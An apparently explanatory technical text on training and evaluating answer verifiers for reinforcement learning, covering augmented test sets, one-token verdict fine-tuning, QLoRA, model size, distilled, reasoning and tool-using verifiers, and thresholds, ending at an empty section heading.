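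Approximate formulas require more care because a numerical test can accept them as exact. One of Zheng and colleagues' prompts lists x − x³/6 as a form of sin x. At x = 0.1 the two differ by less than one ten-millionth, so a test at that point would probably treat them as equal. At x = 2, x − x³/6 is about 0.667 and sin x is about 0.909. A numerical check should therefore use several widely spaced values, and an exact algebraic check is better where possible.

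Algebra engines usually simplify (x² − 1)/(x + 1) to x − 1 and report the two as equal, even though the original expression is undefined at x = −1. This matters if the question is about where a function is defined. Checking that both expressions are defined for the same values would catch the error. An engine may also fail to confirm a correct variant, but that does little harm because the team loses one example without adding a wrong label.

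With multiple-choice questions, the most obvious danger is deleting the correct option. The reference then points to an option that no longer exists, or to a different one that has taken its place. After every change, a program should confirm that the reference option is still present, with the same text and the right new label. It should also check the option that the response chose. If a response wrongly picked C and the program deletes C, the response refers to an option that the question no longer offers.

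It is simplest to exclude questions whose options refer to other options. After renumbering, "both A and C" makes no sense unless the program also changes the letters inside it, and removing an option can make "all of the above" false. An added distractor can turn out to be a correct answer, so a strong model should confirm that each new option is wrong.

Renumbering the response is harder than renumbering the question. A program that replaces every "A" with "I" will also change the article "A" at the start of a sentence. Renumbering the question and having a model answer the new version is safer. That response needs its own label, but its reasoning and final answer will use the new numbering consistently.

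Shortening a response is safe only if it keeps the final answer. If a cut removes the answer, a "correct" label becomes wrong, and under CompassVerifier's rules the response becomes "invalid". A program can separate the final answer from the reasoning before cutting, then confirm that the answer is unchanged.

These checks won't catch every error, so people should also audit a separate sample of each type of alteration.

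### Augmented test sets

Chen and colleagues augmented VAR's training, test and generalisation sets, adding 928 examples to the test set and 1,102 to the generalisation set. This makes the tests more varied, but xVerify had been trained on the same kinds of alteration, while the systems it was compared with had not.

The added cases can't have raised xVerify's score by much. Its seven-billion-parameter version was 97.50% accurate on the augmented test set, so even if it judged all 928 added cases correctly, it was still about 97.05% accurate on the rest. This calculation doesn't account for any existing examples that the developers altered.

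Comparisons with other systems are less certain. The xVerify model judged about 68 more test cases correctly than GPT-4o did when prompted for a direct verdict. Familiarity with the alterations could in principle explain the whole lead, although only about 18 of the 68 cases come from multiple-choice questions, where most of the added examples are. Rule-based verifiers face a larger disadvantage, because about half of the multiple-choice test cases come from the altered sets, where a program that recognises only option letters will reject many correct answers.

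SCI-VerifyBench gives some idea of how well xVerify handles alterations that its developers did not design. xVerify-8B was 95.97% accurate on mathematics in VAR's test set, but on SCI-VerifyBench Zheng and colleagues measured its accuracy as 72.80% on mathematics and 55.60% on physics. Much of the drop is probably because they selected disputed cases, and Zhao and colleagues' later comparison gave the same verifier an overall score five points higher. Even so, a high score on familiar alterations is weak evidence that a verifier will handle new ones well.

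A team can measure how well the verifier handles new answer forms by keeping a few types of alteration out of the training data and using them only in the test set. For example, it might train on scientific notation and number words, then test on unit conversions. It should report accuracy separately for original cases, familiar alterations and new ones. If the verifier does well on the familiar alterations but poorly on the new ones, it has learned particular forms and will probably reject correct answers in others.

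## Fine-tuning a model to output a verdict

Once the examples are labelled, the next step is to train a language model to reproduce the labels. In the simplest design, the model outputs only a verdict of one word or one letter. xVerify and CompassVerifier work this way, but some other verifiers write out their reasoning first.

### One training example as text

The table shows an invented example, with instructions that condense the ones CompassVerifier receives.

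| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Decide whether the final answer in the response matches the reference answer. Treat the reference as correct. Accept equivalent forms. Reply with A for correct, B for incorrect or C for invalid. |
| Question | Sixty bags of rice weigh 450 g each. What is their total mass? |
| Reference answer | 27,000 g |
| Response | There are 60 bags of 450 g each, and 60 × 450 = 27,000. The total mass is 27 kg. |
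| Target | A |

The training software joins the first four parts into one text, and the model learns to continue it with the fifth. xVerify's prompt has the same parts, but the model answers "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the prompt ends with "Judgement:" to mark where the verdict goes.

Training on a fixed target also makes the output easier for a program to read. In their published prompt for CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues first ask for only a letter, then a few lines later for the word CORRECT, INCORRECT or INVALID. A prompted judge could reply in either form, but a model fine-tuned only on letters will nearly always reply with a letter.

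### The loss on the verdict

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning compares these probabilities with the target and computes a loss, which is a number that training tries to reduce. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give the standard loss, which for one example is:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the input, y_t is the target's token at position t, and y_<t is the part of the target before it. A one-letter target has only one term, so the loss is −log p(target). (In practice there is often a second term for a token that ends the output.)

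Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.35 and C 0.05 on the rice example. The target is A, so the loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. If training raises the probability of A to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. If the label had been C, the initial loss would have been −ln 0.05, or 3.00, because the model gave the correct verdict such a low probability.

The same probabilities determine how much the example changes the model. The slope of the loss with respect to each token's raw score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. The slopes here are −0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.05 for C, so a training step raises A's score and lowers the other two. When the model already gives the target a probability of 0.99, the target's slope is only −0.01, and the example barely changes the model.

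The instructions, question, reference and response don't count towards the loss. If they did, the verdict would be only one of about 1,000 terms in the loss for a typical example, and training would mostly teach the model to imitate the responses, including the wrong ones.

An older design adds a separate output to the model that gives a score between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues instead trained verifiers to predict a "Yes" or "No" token, in some cases after reasoning, and found that they were better than the older design at picking the best of several solutions. Their verifiers had no reference answer, so the result may not fully apply to checking answers against one.

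Checking an answer takes less compute when the verdict is a single token, because one pass through the model can process the whole input and produce the probabilities for the first output token. Each further token needs another pass, so a verifier that writes 500 tokens before its verdict needs about 500 more passes, one after another.

In Chen and colleagues' timings, the seven-billion-parameter xVerify model took an average of 67 seconds per 200 responses. CompassJudger-1-7B, a general-purpose judge of the same size, took 316 seconds with the same prompt, probably because it often wrote more than a verdict. The 7B xVerify model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest xVerify model but took only 68% longer, which suggests that fixed overheads made up much of the time. The difference between these two xVerify models would probably be larger in a run of millions of checks.

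### Two complete recipes

| Setting | xVerify | CompassVerifier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 14 models from five families, 0.5B to 32B parameters | Qwen2.5 models with 3B, 7B and 32B parameters |
| Weights that change | Small added matrices (QLoRA, rank 8) | All of them |
| Training examples | 43,204 | 96,832 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
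| Learning-rate schedule | Rises over the first 10% of steps, then falls along a cosine curve | Multiplied by 0.85 after each epoch |
| Examples per step | 8 per GPU | 32 |
| Training steps | About 5,400 on one GPU, or 675 on eight | 3,026 |
| Software | LLaMA-Factory | XTuner |

A training step processes a batch of examples and then updates the weights once. CompassVerifier uses batches of 32 examples, so one epoch takes 96,832 / 32 = 3,026 steps. In xVerify's recipe, each GPU saves memory by processing one example at a time and adding up the results of eight before an update. Chen and colleagues trained on several GPU servers but do not give the number of GPUs, so the number of steps can only be estimated. One pass through the 43,204 examples would take about 5,400 steps with one GPU (8 examples per step), or about 675 with eight GPUs (64 examples per step).

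The learning rate sets the size of each update. If it is too high, training becomes unstable or erases useful abilities, and if it is too low, the model learns little in one epoch. xVerify raises the rate gradually at the start to avoid large updates while the added matrices are still untrained. CompassVerifier's schedule has no effect because the first reduction comes after the only epoch ends. Chen and colleagues chose one epoch and a rate of 0.0001 after what they describe as extensive experiments, but they give no results for other settings.

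QLoRA, which Tim Dettmers and others introduced in 2023, reduces the memory that fine-tuning needs. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, apart from a scaling factor. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

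QLoRA, where the "Q" stands for quantized, stores the unchanged weights with about 4 bits each instead of the usual 16. This reduces the memory for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model from 14 GB to about 3.5 GB. Full fine-tuning with a common optimiser needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's records, or roughly 112 GB for a 7B model and 512 GB for a 32B model. Liu and colleagues used eight 80 GB GPUs, or 640 GB in total, and the long sequences also need memory.

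The two verifiers' scores do not show which method is better, because the verifiers also differ in their training data and starting models. QLoRA is easier to start with, since a small team can run it on one GPU and compare several models before paying for full fine-tuning.

### Choosing the size of the model

xVerify gained little from larger models on its own test set. The table gives its accuracy for the six Qwen2.5 models, which differ mainly in size.

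| Parameters | VAR test set | VAR generalisation set | Mathematics in the generalisation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 96.85% | 95.53% | 91.94% |
| 1.5B | 97.17% | 96.03% | 93.12% |
| 3B | 97.27% | 96.23% | 94.15% |
| 7B | 97.50% | 96.37% | 94.87% |
| 14B | 97.16% | 96.65% | 95.74% |
| 32B | 97.40% | 96.60% | 95.59% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models above 7B did slightly worse on the test set because they overfitted, meaning that they learned details of the training data that do not hold elsewhere. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. The 7B and 32B models differ by about six verdicts out of 6,122, which could easily be chance. An overfitted model should also lose more accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the 32B model lost less than the 7B model on the generalisation set (0.8 points compared with 1.1).

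A simpler explanation is that most test cases are easy enough for a small model, and some of the rest have doubtful labels that no model can match reliably. Size clearly helped on the harder mathematics questions in the generalisation set, where the 0.5B model made about 157 errors on 1,948 cases and the 32B model made about 86. On classification questions in the same set, both models were 98.53% accurate.

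CompassVerifier's results also fit this explanation. Its accuracy on VerifierBench, which leaves out easy cases, rose from 85.0% at 3B to 87.5% at 7B and 90.8% at 32B. Between 3B and 32B, accuracy rose only from 95.7% to 96.2% on multiple-choice answers, but from 68.8% to 79.9% on formulas and from 80.8% to 93.6% on questions with several parts.

However, larger models do not always do better on hard test cases. Liu and colleagues also ran three xVerify models on VerifierBench, and accuracy was 79.8% at 0.5B, 80.8% at 8B and 79.0% at 9B. The difficulty of the training data may matter too, because easy examples soon produce almost no loss and so give a larger model little chance to learn distinctions that a smaller one cannot. The xVerify comparison is weak evidence for this, because the three models come from different families and VAR's labelling rules differ from VerifierBench's. A direct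 test would be to train several model sizes on each dataset with the same method and run them all on both test sets.

A model's family can matter as much as its size. The 27B xVerify model based on Gemma 2 was 93.99% accurate on the generalisation set's mathematics questions, slightly below the 3B Qwen model. Newer models may also do better at the same size. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-4B nearly matched CompassVerifier-32B with no training as a verifier. A team should therefore fine-tune two or three sizes of a recent model and compare them on the hardest answer types it expects, since an overall average can hide the benefit of a larger model.

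### Verifiers distilled from larger models

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this without human labelling in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. They wanted to use reinforcement learning on school mathematics questions and on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects. Rules could not check many of the answers, because only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the college questions had a single numerical answer.

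The researchers took 20,000 questions from each collection and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them with reinforcement learning. The model wrote four responses to each question, and the teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each response to provide the reward. This training also produced 160,000 labelled examples (40,000 questions × 4 responses). The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these examples for one epoch (1,250 steps with a batch size of 128). They excluded the 40,000 questions from later experiments.

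The responses came from a model that was improving as it trained, so they had the same changing quality and untidy formatting as the responses a verifier checks in reinforcement learning. VAR and VerifierBench use responses from finished models, which may be less realistic for this purpose.

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained a model with rewards from each one and measured how well it answered mathematics questions. The model scored 62.7% with the 72B teacher, 58.8% with an untrained 7B judge, and 62.5% with the trained 7B verifier, so fine-tuning closed nearly all of the gap. On the college questions, the trained verifier led to slightly better results than the teacher with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and slightly worse results with two others.

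The teacher also graded these final results, which may favour a verifier trained on its labels. If the teacher consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the verifier can learn to accept it, the model trained with that verifier can learn to produce it, and the teacher will still mark it correct in the final evaluation. The teacher agreed closely with GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on mathematics and 0.88 on the college questions, but this does not rule out errors that both models make.

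In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) distilled a smaller verifier from Gemini 2.0, starting with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This verifier, general-verifier, is the 1.5-billion-parameter model that did well at rechecking answers in Huang and colleagues' study. According to the *General-Reasoner* slides, Gemini answered each question and then compared its short answer with the reference. The verifier learned to reproduce both the comparison and the verdict, so it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

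Ma and colleagues' question set has about 230,000 questions with eight Gemini solutions each, or up to 1.84 million answers that could be used to train a verifier. They dropped questions that Gemini got right every time or wrong every time, so each remaining question has at least one correct and one wrong answer. This helps balance the labels.

### How much of the response to include

These verifiers differ in how much of the response they receive. xVerify and CompassVerifier receive the whole response, Su and colleagues' verifier receives only the last non-empty line, and general-verifier receives a short answer that another program extracts.

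Giving the verifier only the last line of a response takes less compute and leaves out intermediate results that could mislead it. But that line may be a closing remark, or it may answer only the last part of a question. The second problem could affect Su and colleagues' mathematics data, where some reference answers cover several sub-questions. They prompt the verifier to reject anything unclear or incomplete, so it could wrongly reject a correct response that gives its answers on separate lines.

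Passing the whole response avoids these errors but requires a model that can handle the length. Among xVerify's base models, the Gemma 2 models accept about 8,000 tokens, Phi-4 16,000, and the others 128,000. Some responses in VAR exceed 6,000 characters, or about 1,500 tokens in English, but reasoning models can write more than ten times as much. CompassVerifier's training allowed sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 4,096 for Su and colleagues' verifier.

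If an input is longer than the verifier's token limit, software often cuts off the end, where the final answer usually is. Developers should therefore count the tokens in each example and choose what to remove. If the response marks where its reasoning ends, the verifier may need only the text after that marker. Otherwise, the program can keep roughly the last 2,000 tokens, which is safer than keeping only one line. The program should shorten training examples and new responses in the same way.

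### One prompt or many

xVerify learned from a single prompt and CompassVerifier from many. Like xVerify, Su and colleagues' verifier could not follow the prompt supplied with VerifyBench.

CompassVerifier could, but its F1 score on the harder part of VerifyBench fell from 81.1% to 74.3% for the 32B model and from 77.4% to 75.0% for the 3B model. With that prompt, the larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one. Untrained models were also sensitive to the prompt. The F1 score of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 61.7% to 50.0%.

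One prompt is enough for a team that controls how it runs the verifier. The team can store the prompt with the model and retest whenever the prompt changes. If the instructions come first and never change, the server can process them once and reuse the result for every check.

Varied prompts make more sense for a verifier that other people will use, but training on reworded prompts with unchanged verdicts could also teach the model to ignore real differences in the rules, such as a 1% tolerance in one prompt and exact equality in another. To learn to follow such rules, the verifier needs pairs of examples with the same question and response but different rules and labels. For instance, if the reference is 3.14, a response of 3.146 could be labeled correct under the 1% tolerance and incorrect under exact equality.

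### Setting a threshold on the verdict

The probability of the verdict token also indicates how confident the verifier is. Zhang and colleagues rank solutions by the probability of "Yes", and a verifier with a reference answer can use the probability of "correct" in the same way. By default, the verifier outputs the most probable label, so with two labels it accepts a response if "correct" has a probability above 0.5.

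Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. The table uses invented counts for 100 responses, 40 of which are correct.

| Accept if the probability of "correct" is above | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 1 | 75.0% | 97.5% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 85.7% | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 94.1% | 80.0% | 86.5% |

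F1 is highest here at a threshold of 0.5, but a team that considers false positives more harmful than false negatives might prefer 0.8. It could also use two thresholds, accepting responses above 0.8, rejecting those below 0.2 and sending the rest to a larger model.

One-letter labels make the probability easier to read, because a word such as "Incorrect" may consist of several tokens, and two word labels could begin with the same token. Some probability may also go to tokens that are not labels, so the program should divide the probability of A by the combined probability of A, B and C.

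A threshold is useful only if the verifier is less confident when it is wrong. Fine-tuning on one-token labels can push nearly all the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and moving the threshold then changes few verdicts. Su and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they rewarded responses with the verifier's probability that they were correct, instead of with 0 or 1. On mathematics, the two kinds of reward gave about the same results, which they attribute to very confident verdicts. On the college questions, the probability reward raised the trained model's score from 27.3% to 31.2% with one algorithm and from 28.1% to 30.0% with another, but did not improve it with a third.

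The team should choose the threshold using labelled responses kept separate from the training and final test data. The share of correct answers in those responses should be about the same as in actual use, because precision at any threshold depends on that share. Each new version of the verifier needs its own threshold, since a probability of 0.8 may not mean the same thing from one version to the next.

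## Verifiers that reason or calculate before deciding

A verifier that outputs only a verdict has to do all its checking in one pass through the model. That is enough to match one option letter with another, but some comparisons need intermediate steps. Suppose the reference answer is (2x − 7)/((x + 1)(x − 2)) and the response gives 3/(x + 1) − 1/(x − 2). Over a common denominator, the response's numerator is 3(x − 2) − (x + 1), which simplifies to 2x − 7, so the two answers are equal. A verifier that writes out this calculation first can use it when it produces the verdict.

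Unit conversions need arithmetic too, and an answer with several parts needs a separate check of each part. Formulas were also the hardest type of answer for CompassVerifier, which gives its verdict directly. In late 2025, two groups therefore trained small verifiers to reason or calculate before deciding. One group's verifier writes a short analysis, and the other's can also run code.

### Fine-tuning on written analyses

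SCI-Verifier, which Zheng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, writes an analysis before deciding. They trained two sizes from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The training data were the 14,000 examples they had built alongside SCI-VerifyBench. These examples exclude cases on which the labelling models disagreed substantially.

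In the first stage, large models wrote analyses of the training examples. The researchers' prompt for this kind of checking tells the model to check whether the response is complete, compare its final answer with the reference, and then give a verdict, without solving the problem itself. The researchers generated several outputs and kept only those that ended in the right label, a method called rejection sampling.

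When a reasoning model had written one of the remaining analyses, they kept only the summary that follows its long reasoning. They discarded analyses from other models that were too long or badly structured. They then trained the small model for two epochs to reproduce the analyses that were left. The loss covers every token of the analysis, so in a 500-token target the verdict is only one of 500 terms.

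Keeping only the analyses that end in the right label removes less faulty reasoning for verifiers than for models that solve problems, because a guessed verdict is right about half the time, while a guessed solution to a mathematics problem is rarely right. If a model guesses in all four of its analyses of an example, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. If the label is wrong, the filter keeps only the analyses that end in the wrong verdict. A team should therefore have people or a second model check the steps in a sample of the analyses it keeps.

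When Zheng and colleagues trained on the complete reasoning instead of short analyses, accuracy did not improve and the outputs became much longer. Their published settings limit training sequences to 1,024 tokens, although the average response in their test set has 2,980. The limit could cut off the final answer, which is worth checking before repeating the method.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

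Fine-tuning teaches the verifier to imitate analyses that another model wrote. In the second stage, it writes its own. For each example it produces a group of analyses, and a program compares each verdict with the label. An analysis earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches and 0 if not. The training algorithm, DAPO, then works out how much better or worse each analysis did than the rest of its group:

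A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward for analysis i, and A_i is its advantage. Training makes the tokens in an analysis more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose six of eight analyses reach the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right analysis has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the example provides no training signal. DAPO leaves such examples out, so training concentrates on cases that the verifier gets right only some of the time.

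Zheng and colleagues added a penalty for outputs over a set length. The penalty grows in proportion to the excess, up to a hard limit. They also balanced the two labels in the training data.

Fine-tuning alone gave fairly good results. Reinforcement learning gave poor results when applied directly to the base model, but worked much better when it started from a model that could already reason. Combining the two stages gave the highest accuracy, especially across different test sets.

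The table lists accuracy on three test sets and the range of average output lengths across those sets. The general models in the table reasoned before answering.

| Verifier | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | VerifyBench-Hard | Output tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 85.40% | 92.37% | 88.90% | 470–703 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 86.28% | 93.01% | 90.30% | 394–637 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 74.44% | 84.42% | 83.40% | 1,467–2,120 |
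| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 74.52% | 85.55% | 84.40% | 1,033–1,858 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 84.92% | 91.80% | 90.40% | 203–385 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 78.00% | 89.88% | 88.30% | 1 (212 on SCI-VerifyBench) |

SCI-Verifier-8B was about as accurate as GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. It beat the prompted Qwen3-8B by 11.8 points on SCI-VerifyBench, but that test set came from the same process as SCI-Verifier's training data, so part of the gain may come from learning the test's conventions. The gains of 7.5 and 5.9 points on the other two test sets are better evidence, although SCI-Verifier could have learned some of VerifierBench's rules from CompassVerifier-32B, one of the five models that labelled its training data.

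The gains were uneven across subjects. On chemistry, SCI-Verifier-8B scored 80.6%, slightly below xVerify-8B's 80.8% and well below GPT-5's 88.0%. Many chemistry cases depend on whether two names refer to the same compound, and writing an analysis helps little if the model lacks that knowledge.

Training also made the verifier less sensitive to changes in its prompt. When the prompt was replaced with an adapted version of xVerify's, both sizes of SCI-Verifier lost less than one percentage point on SCI-VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard. With the same change, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a general model, fell from 88.7% to 75.4% on VerifyBench-Hard.

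### Running code

A verifier that writes out its analysis can still make arithmetic mistakes. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) classified the errors behind about 63,000 cases on which verifiers had disagreed. Calculation errors were the most common, at 25%, followed by failures to compare long strings or sequences exactly, at 20%. The researchers gave their verifier, CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, a Python interpreter and a unit converter.

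In one of their examples, the problem is to find how long a block takes to slide down a moving wedge. The response gives 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5 seconds, and the reference is √(1604(2 + √3)/505) seconds. The verifier writes a few lines of Python to evaluate both. A separate, isolated program runs the code and returns 4.887 and 3.443, and the verifier outputs "Incorrect". The verifier writes new code for each case, whereas Zhao and colleagues use fixed code modules. New code can handle unfamiliar formulas but can also contain new mistakes.

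Training began with records of models using the tools. The researchers kept those that contained a tool call and ended in the right verdict, removed the models' private reasoning, and dropped any record longer than 200 tokens. The paper gives the number of examples as 29,339 in one place and 8,523 in another. The smaller set has 2,500 examples with Python, 1,500 with unit conversion, 3,000 with no tool and 1,523 covering rare kinds of error. The examples without a tool teach the verifier that many checks do not need one. The loss excludes the text a tool returns because the verifier should learn to use that text rather than predict it.

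For the reinforcement-learning stage, the researchers collected harder examples. OpenAI's o3 wrote new cases modelled on ones the verifier had got wrong, the verifier attempted them, and the researchers kept only the ones it got wrong. Four rounds of this produced 9,456 examples.

Keeping failures also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose o3 writes 1,000 cases and mislabels 30, and the verifier misjudges 15% of all cases. About 146 of the apparent failures will be real mistakes by the verifier, and about 26 will be cases that it judged correctly but o3 mislabelled. The share of wrong labels therefore rises from 3% in the full set to about 15% in the cases kept. A second model should check the labels before training, since each wrong label rewards the verifier for a mistake.

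The reward depends on both the verdict and the use of tools:

| | Used a tool | Did not use a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

This strongly encourages tool calls. The verifier's expected reward is 1.5p − 0.5 without a tool and 1.5q with one, where p and q are its probabilities of being right in each case. Calling a tool earns a higher expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a right verdict by more than 33 percentage points. A bonus this large can get a model that rarely uses its tools to use them, but it also rewards needless calls. Giving the bonus only when the attempts without a tool mostly fail would avoid this.

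After reinforcement learning, the verifier's accuracy on cases where it called a tool rose from 76.9% to 90.0%. Some of that rise could come from calling tools on more of the easy cases, but overall accuracy was also lower without reinforcement learning. Without the first training stage, the model often made faulty tool calls or got stuck repeating them, and accuracy fell sharply.

A verifier can calculate exactly and still compare the wrong value. In another of the paper's examples, the response is −7.00 kJ/mol and the reference is 5.48 × 10²² eV per mole. The verifier passes 7.0 to the converter without the minus sign and gets 4.37 × 10²². Its verdict of "Incorrect" is still right, because that value doesn't match the reference either. If the reference had been 4.37 × 10²², however, the missing sign could have led the verifier to accept a wrong answer.

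A third example asks for an RNA sequence that folds into a given shape. The verifier uses Python to test whether the response and the reference are the same string. But different sequences can fold into the same shape, and Zheng and colleagues list such sequences as equivalent answers. The matching rules have to specify whether a verifier should accept them, because a tool cannot determine that.

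### When reasoning improves a verdict

Chen and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o seem to contradict these results. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step instead of giving a direct verdict, it correctly judged about 17 fewer of the 6,468 cases in VAR's generalisation set and about 34 more of the 6,122 in the test set. But most VAR cases are easy, and direct verdicts were already right about 96% of the time.

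Reasoning has more room to help on hard cases. The table gives results that Feng and colleagues measured for verifiers with and without it.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | Output tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier-4B, direct verdict | 95.7% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 1 |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% | 95 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, prompted to reason | 94.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 870 |
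| CoSineVerifier-32B, direct verdict | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.4% | 1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, direct verdict | 96.3% | 88.9% | 85.3% | 1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, prompted to reason | 95.9% | 86.5% | 85.5% | 213 |

The four-billion-parameter verifier that can use tools scored higher than the direct version by 0.9 points on the main VerifyBench set, 3.8 on SCI-VerifyBench and 6.5 on VerifyBench-Hard. Reasoning and tools may not explain the whole difference, because the two versions started from different Qwen3 models and only the one with tools went through reinforcement learning.

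These scores cannot be compared directly with those in the SCI-Verifier table. Qwen3-4B scored 74.4% on SCI-VerifyBench in Zheng and colleagues' tests and 82.0% in Feng and colleagues', so CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B's 3.4-point lead over SCI-Verifier-8B on that set could come entirely from differences in testing. Its 1.6-point lead on VerifyBench-Hard is more credible, because Qwen3-4B scored lower there in Feng and colleagues' tests than in Zheng and colleagues'.

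Prompting a verifier to reason can lower its accuracy if it was trained to output only a letter. CompassVerifier-32B, which was trained this way, lost 2.4 points on VerifyBench-Hard when a prompt asked it to reason, and the 7B version lost 2.6. But Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning improved the accuracy of the general models they tested on VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard. They also trained models on the same data with and without written analyses, and the models trained without them were substantially less accurate. This is the most direct evidence that the reasoning itself helps, at least on scientific answers.

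By contrast, writing an analysis first did not improve TinyV's results. But TinyV receives only a short extracted answer, so it has less to work through. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when the comparison takes several steps.

Reasoning can also hurt if the verifier solves the question again and trusts its own solution over the reference. Output lengths suggest that general models do re-solve some questions, though this evidence is indirect. On VerifierBench, Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote an average of 5,044 tokens per check and was 88.4% accurate, while SCI-Verifier-8B averaged 637 tokens and was 93.0% accurate. But reasoning can also make a model follow the reference more closely, as it did for Qwen3-30B in Lee and colleagues' tests with deliberately wrong references.

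Swapped references like these are a good test of whether a verifier is re-solving the question. If its verdict does not change when the reference does, it is probably relying on its own answer. Filtering the training analyses by their final label will not remove this behavior, because a model that solves the question correctly usually reaches the right verdict too. Filtering them by length is more likely to help.

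The cost of reasoning depends mostly on the number of output tokens. At the $4.50 per million output tokens assumed earlier for a small hosted model, the output for a million checks would cost about $430 at CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B's average length, about $2,900 at the length of SCI-Verifier-8B's outputs on VerifierBench, and about $9,500 at Qwen3-4B's. A team running a small model on its own GPUs would pay less, but the relative costs would be similar.

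A small verifier that reasons can need less computation than a large one that does not. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For a 3,000-token input, a 32B model that gives its verdict directly uses about 192 trillion operations, while a 4B model that also writes 95 tokens uses about 25 trillion. The small model's speed advantage is less than this ratio because it writes its tokens one after another and may have to wait for a tool.

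A team can avoid most of the extra computation by using a reasoning verifier only for hard cases. If formulas, unit conversions and multi-part answers make up 10% of its checks, and it sends only those to a verifier that writes 500 tokens, the average is about 51 output tokens per check. Choosing these cases by answer type is safer than relying on the direct verifier's confidence, which may be high even when its verdict is wrong.

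### Training on the current model's own responses

A verifier used in reinforcement learning checks the responses of one model, called the policy, but it is usually trained on responses from other models. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used training responses from the policy itself, Qwen3-1.7B. The policy answered a set of hard mathematics questions 16 times each, and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, labelled every response as correct or incorrect. On 168 difficult comparisons of equations, matrices and similar answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human annotators 95% of the time.

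After balancing the labels, the researchers had 18,774 examples, which they used to train Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 when the model's score for a response matched the teacher's and 0 otherwise. The model could already reason, so it needed no separate fine-tuning stage. One version received the reference answer and another did not.

The responses all came from the policy before its own training. The method never refreshes them, so the verifier stays fixed while the policy changes over as many as 1,000 training steps, and the data match the policy well only at the start.

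With reference answers, training raised the verifier's accuracy on held-out responses to 92%, from about 88% based on the paper's other figures. A policy trained with the trained verifier's rewards averaged 43.2% on five mathematics competitions, compared with 41.2% when the untrained Qwen3-32B was the verifier. The competitions have only about 150 questions in total, so the two-point gain is uncertain.

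Aggarwal and colleagues tested the effect of the source of the responses only for the version without reference answers. The policy averaged 43.4% when that version had learned from the policy's own responses, 41.1% when it had learned from Llama-3.1-8B's, and 40.4% when it had learned from Qwen3-8B's. Untrained Qwen3-32B led to an average of 41.9%, so training on another model's responses was slightly worse than not training. The source probably matters less for a verifier that has the reference, because it only has to compare two answers and depends less on knowing the policy's typical mistakes.

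Su and colleagues trained their verifier on a wider range of responses by collecting them throughout a reinforcement-learning run. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge continuously alongside the policy. On a task that converts SMILES notation into chemical formulas, a 32B judge led to better results than ordinary right-or-wrong rewards after 4,000 steps. This may be because the judge can score two wrong answers differently, whereas right-or-wrong rewards give no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. However, this judge is not a verifier in the sense used here, because a verifier has to stay accurate throughout and the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy improved.

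A team can adapt a verifier to a changing policy without training it continuously. At regular intervals during a run, the teacher can label a few hundred new responses, and the team can compare those labels with the verifier's verdicts. If agreement has fallen, the team can add newly labelled responses to the training data and retrain the verifier before continuing the run.

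## Testing a trained verifier

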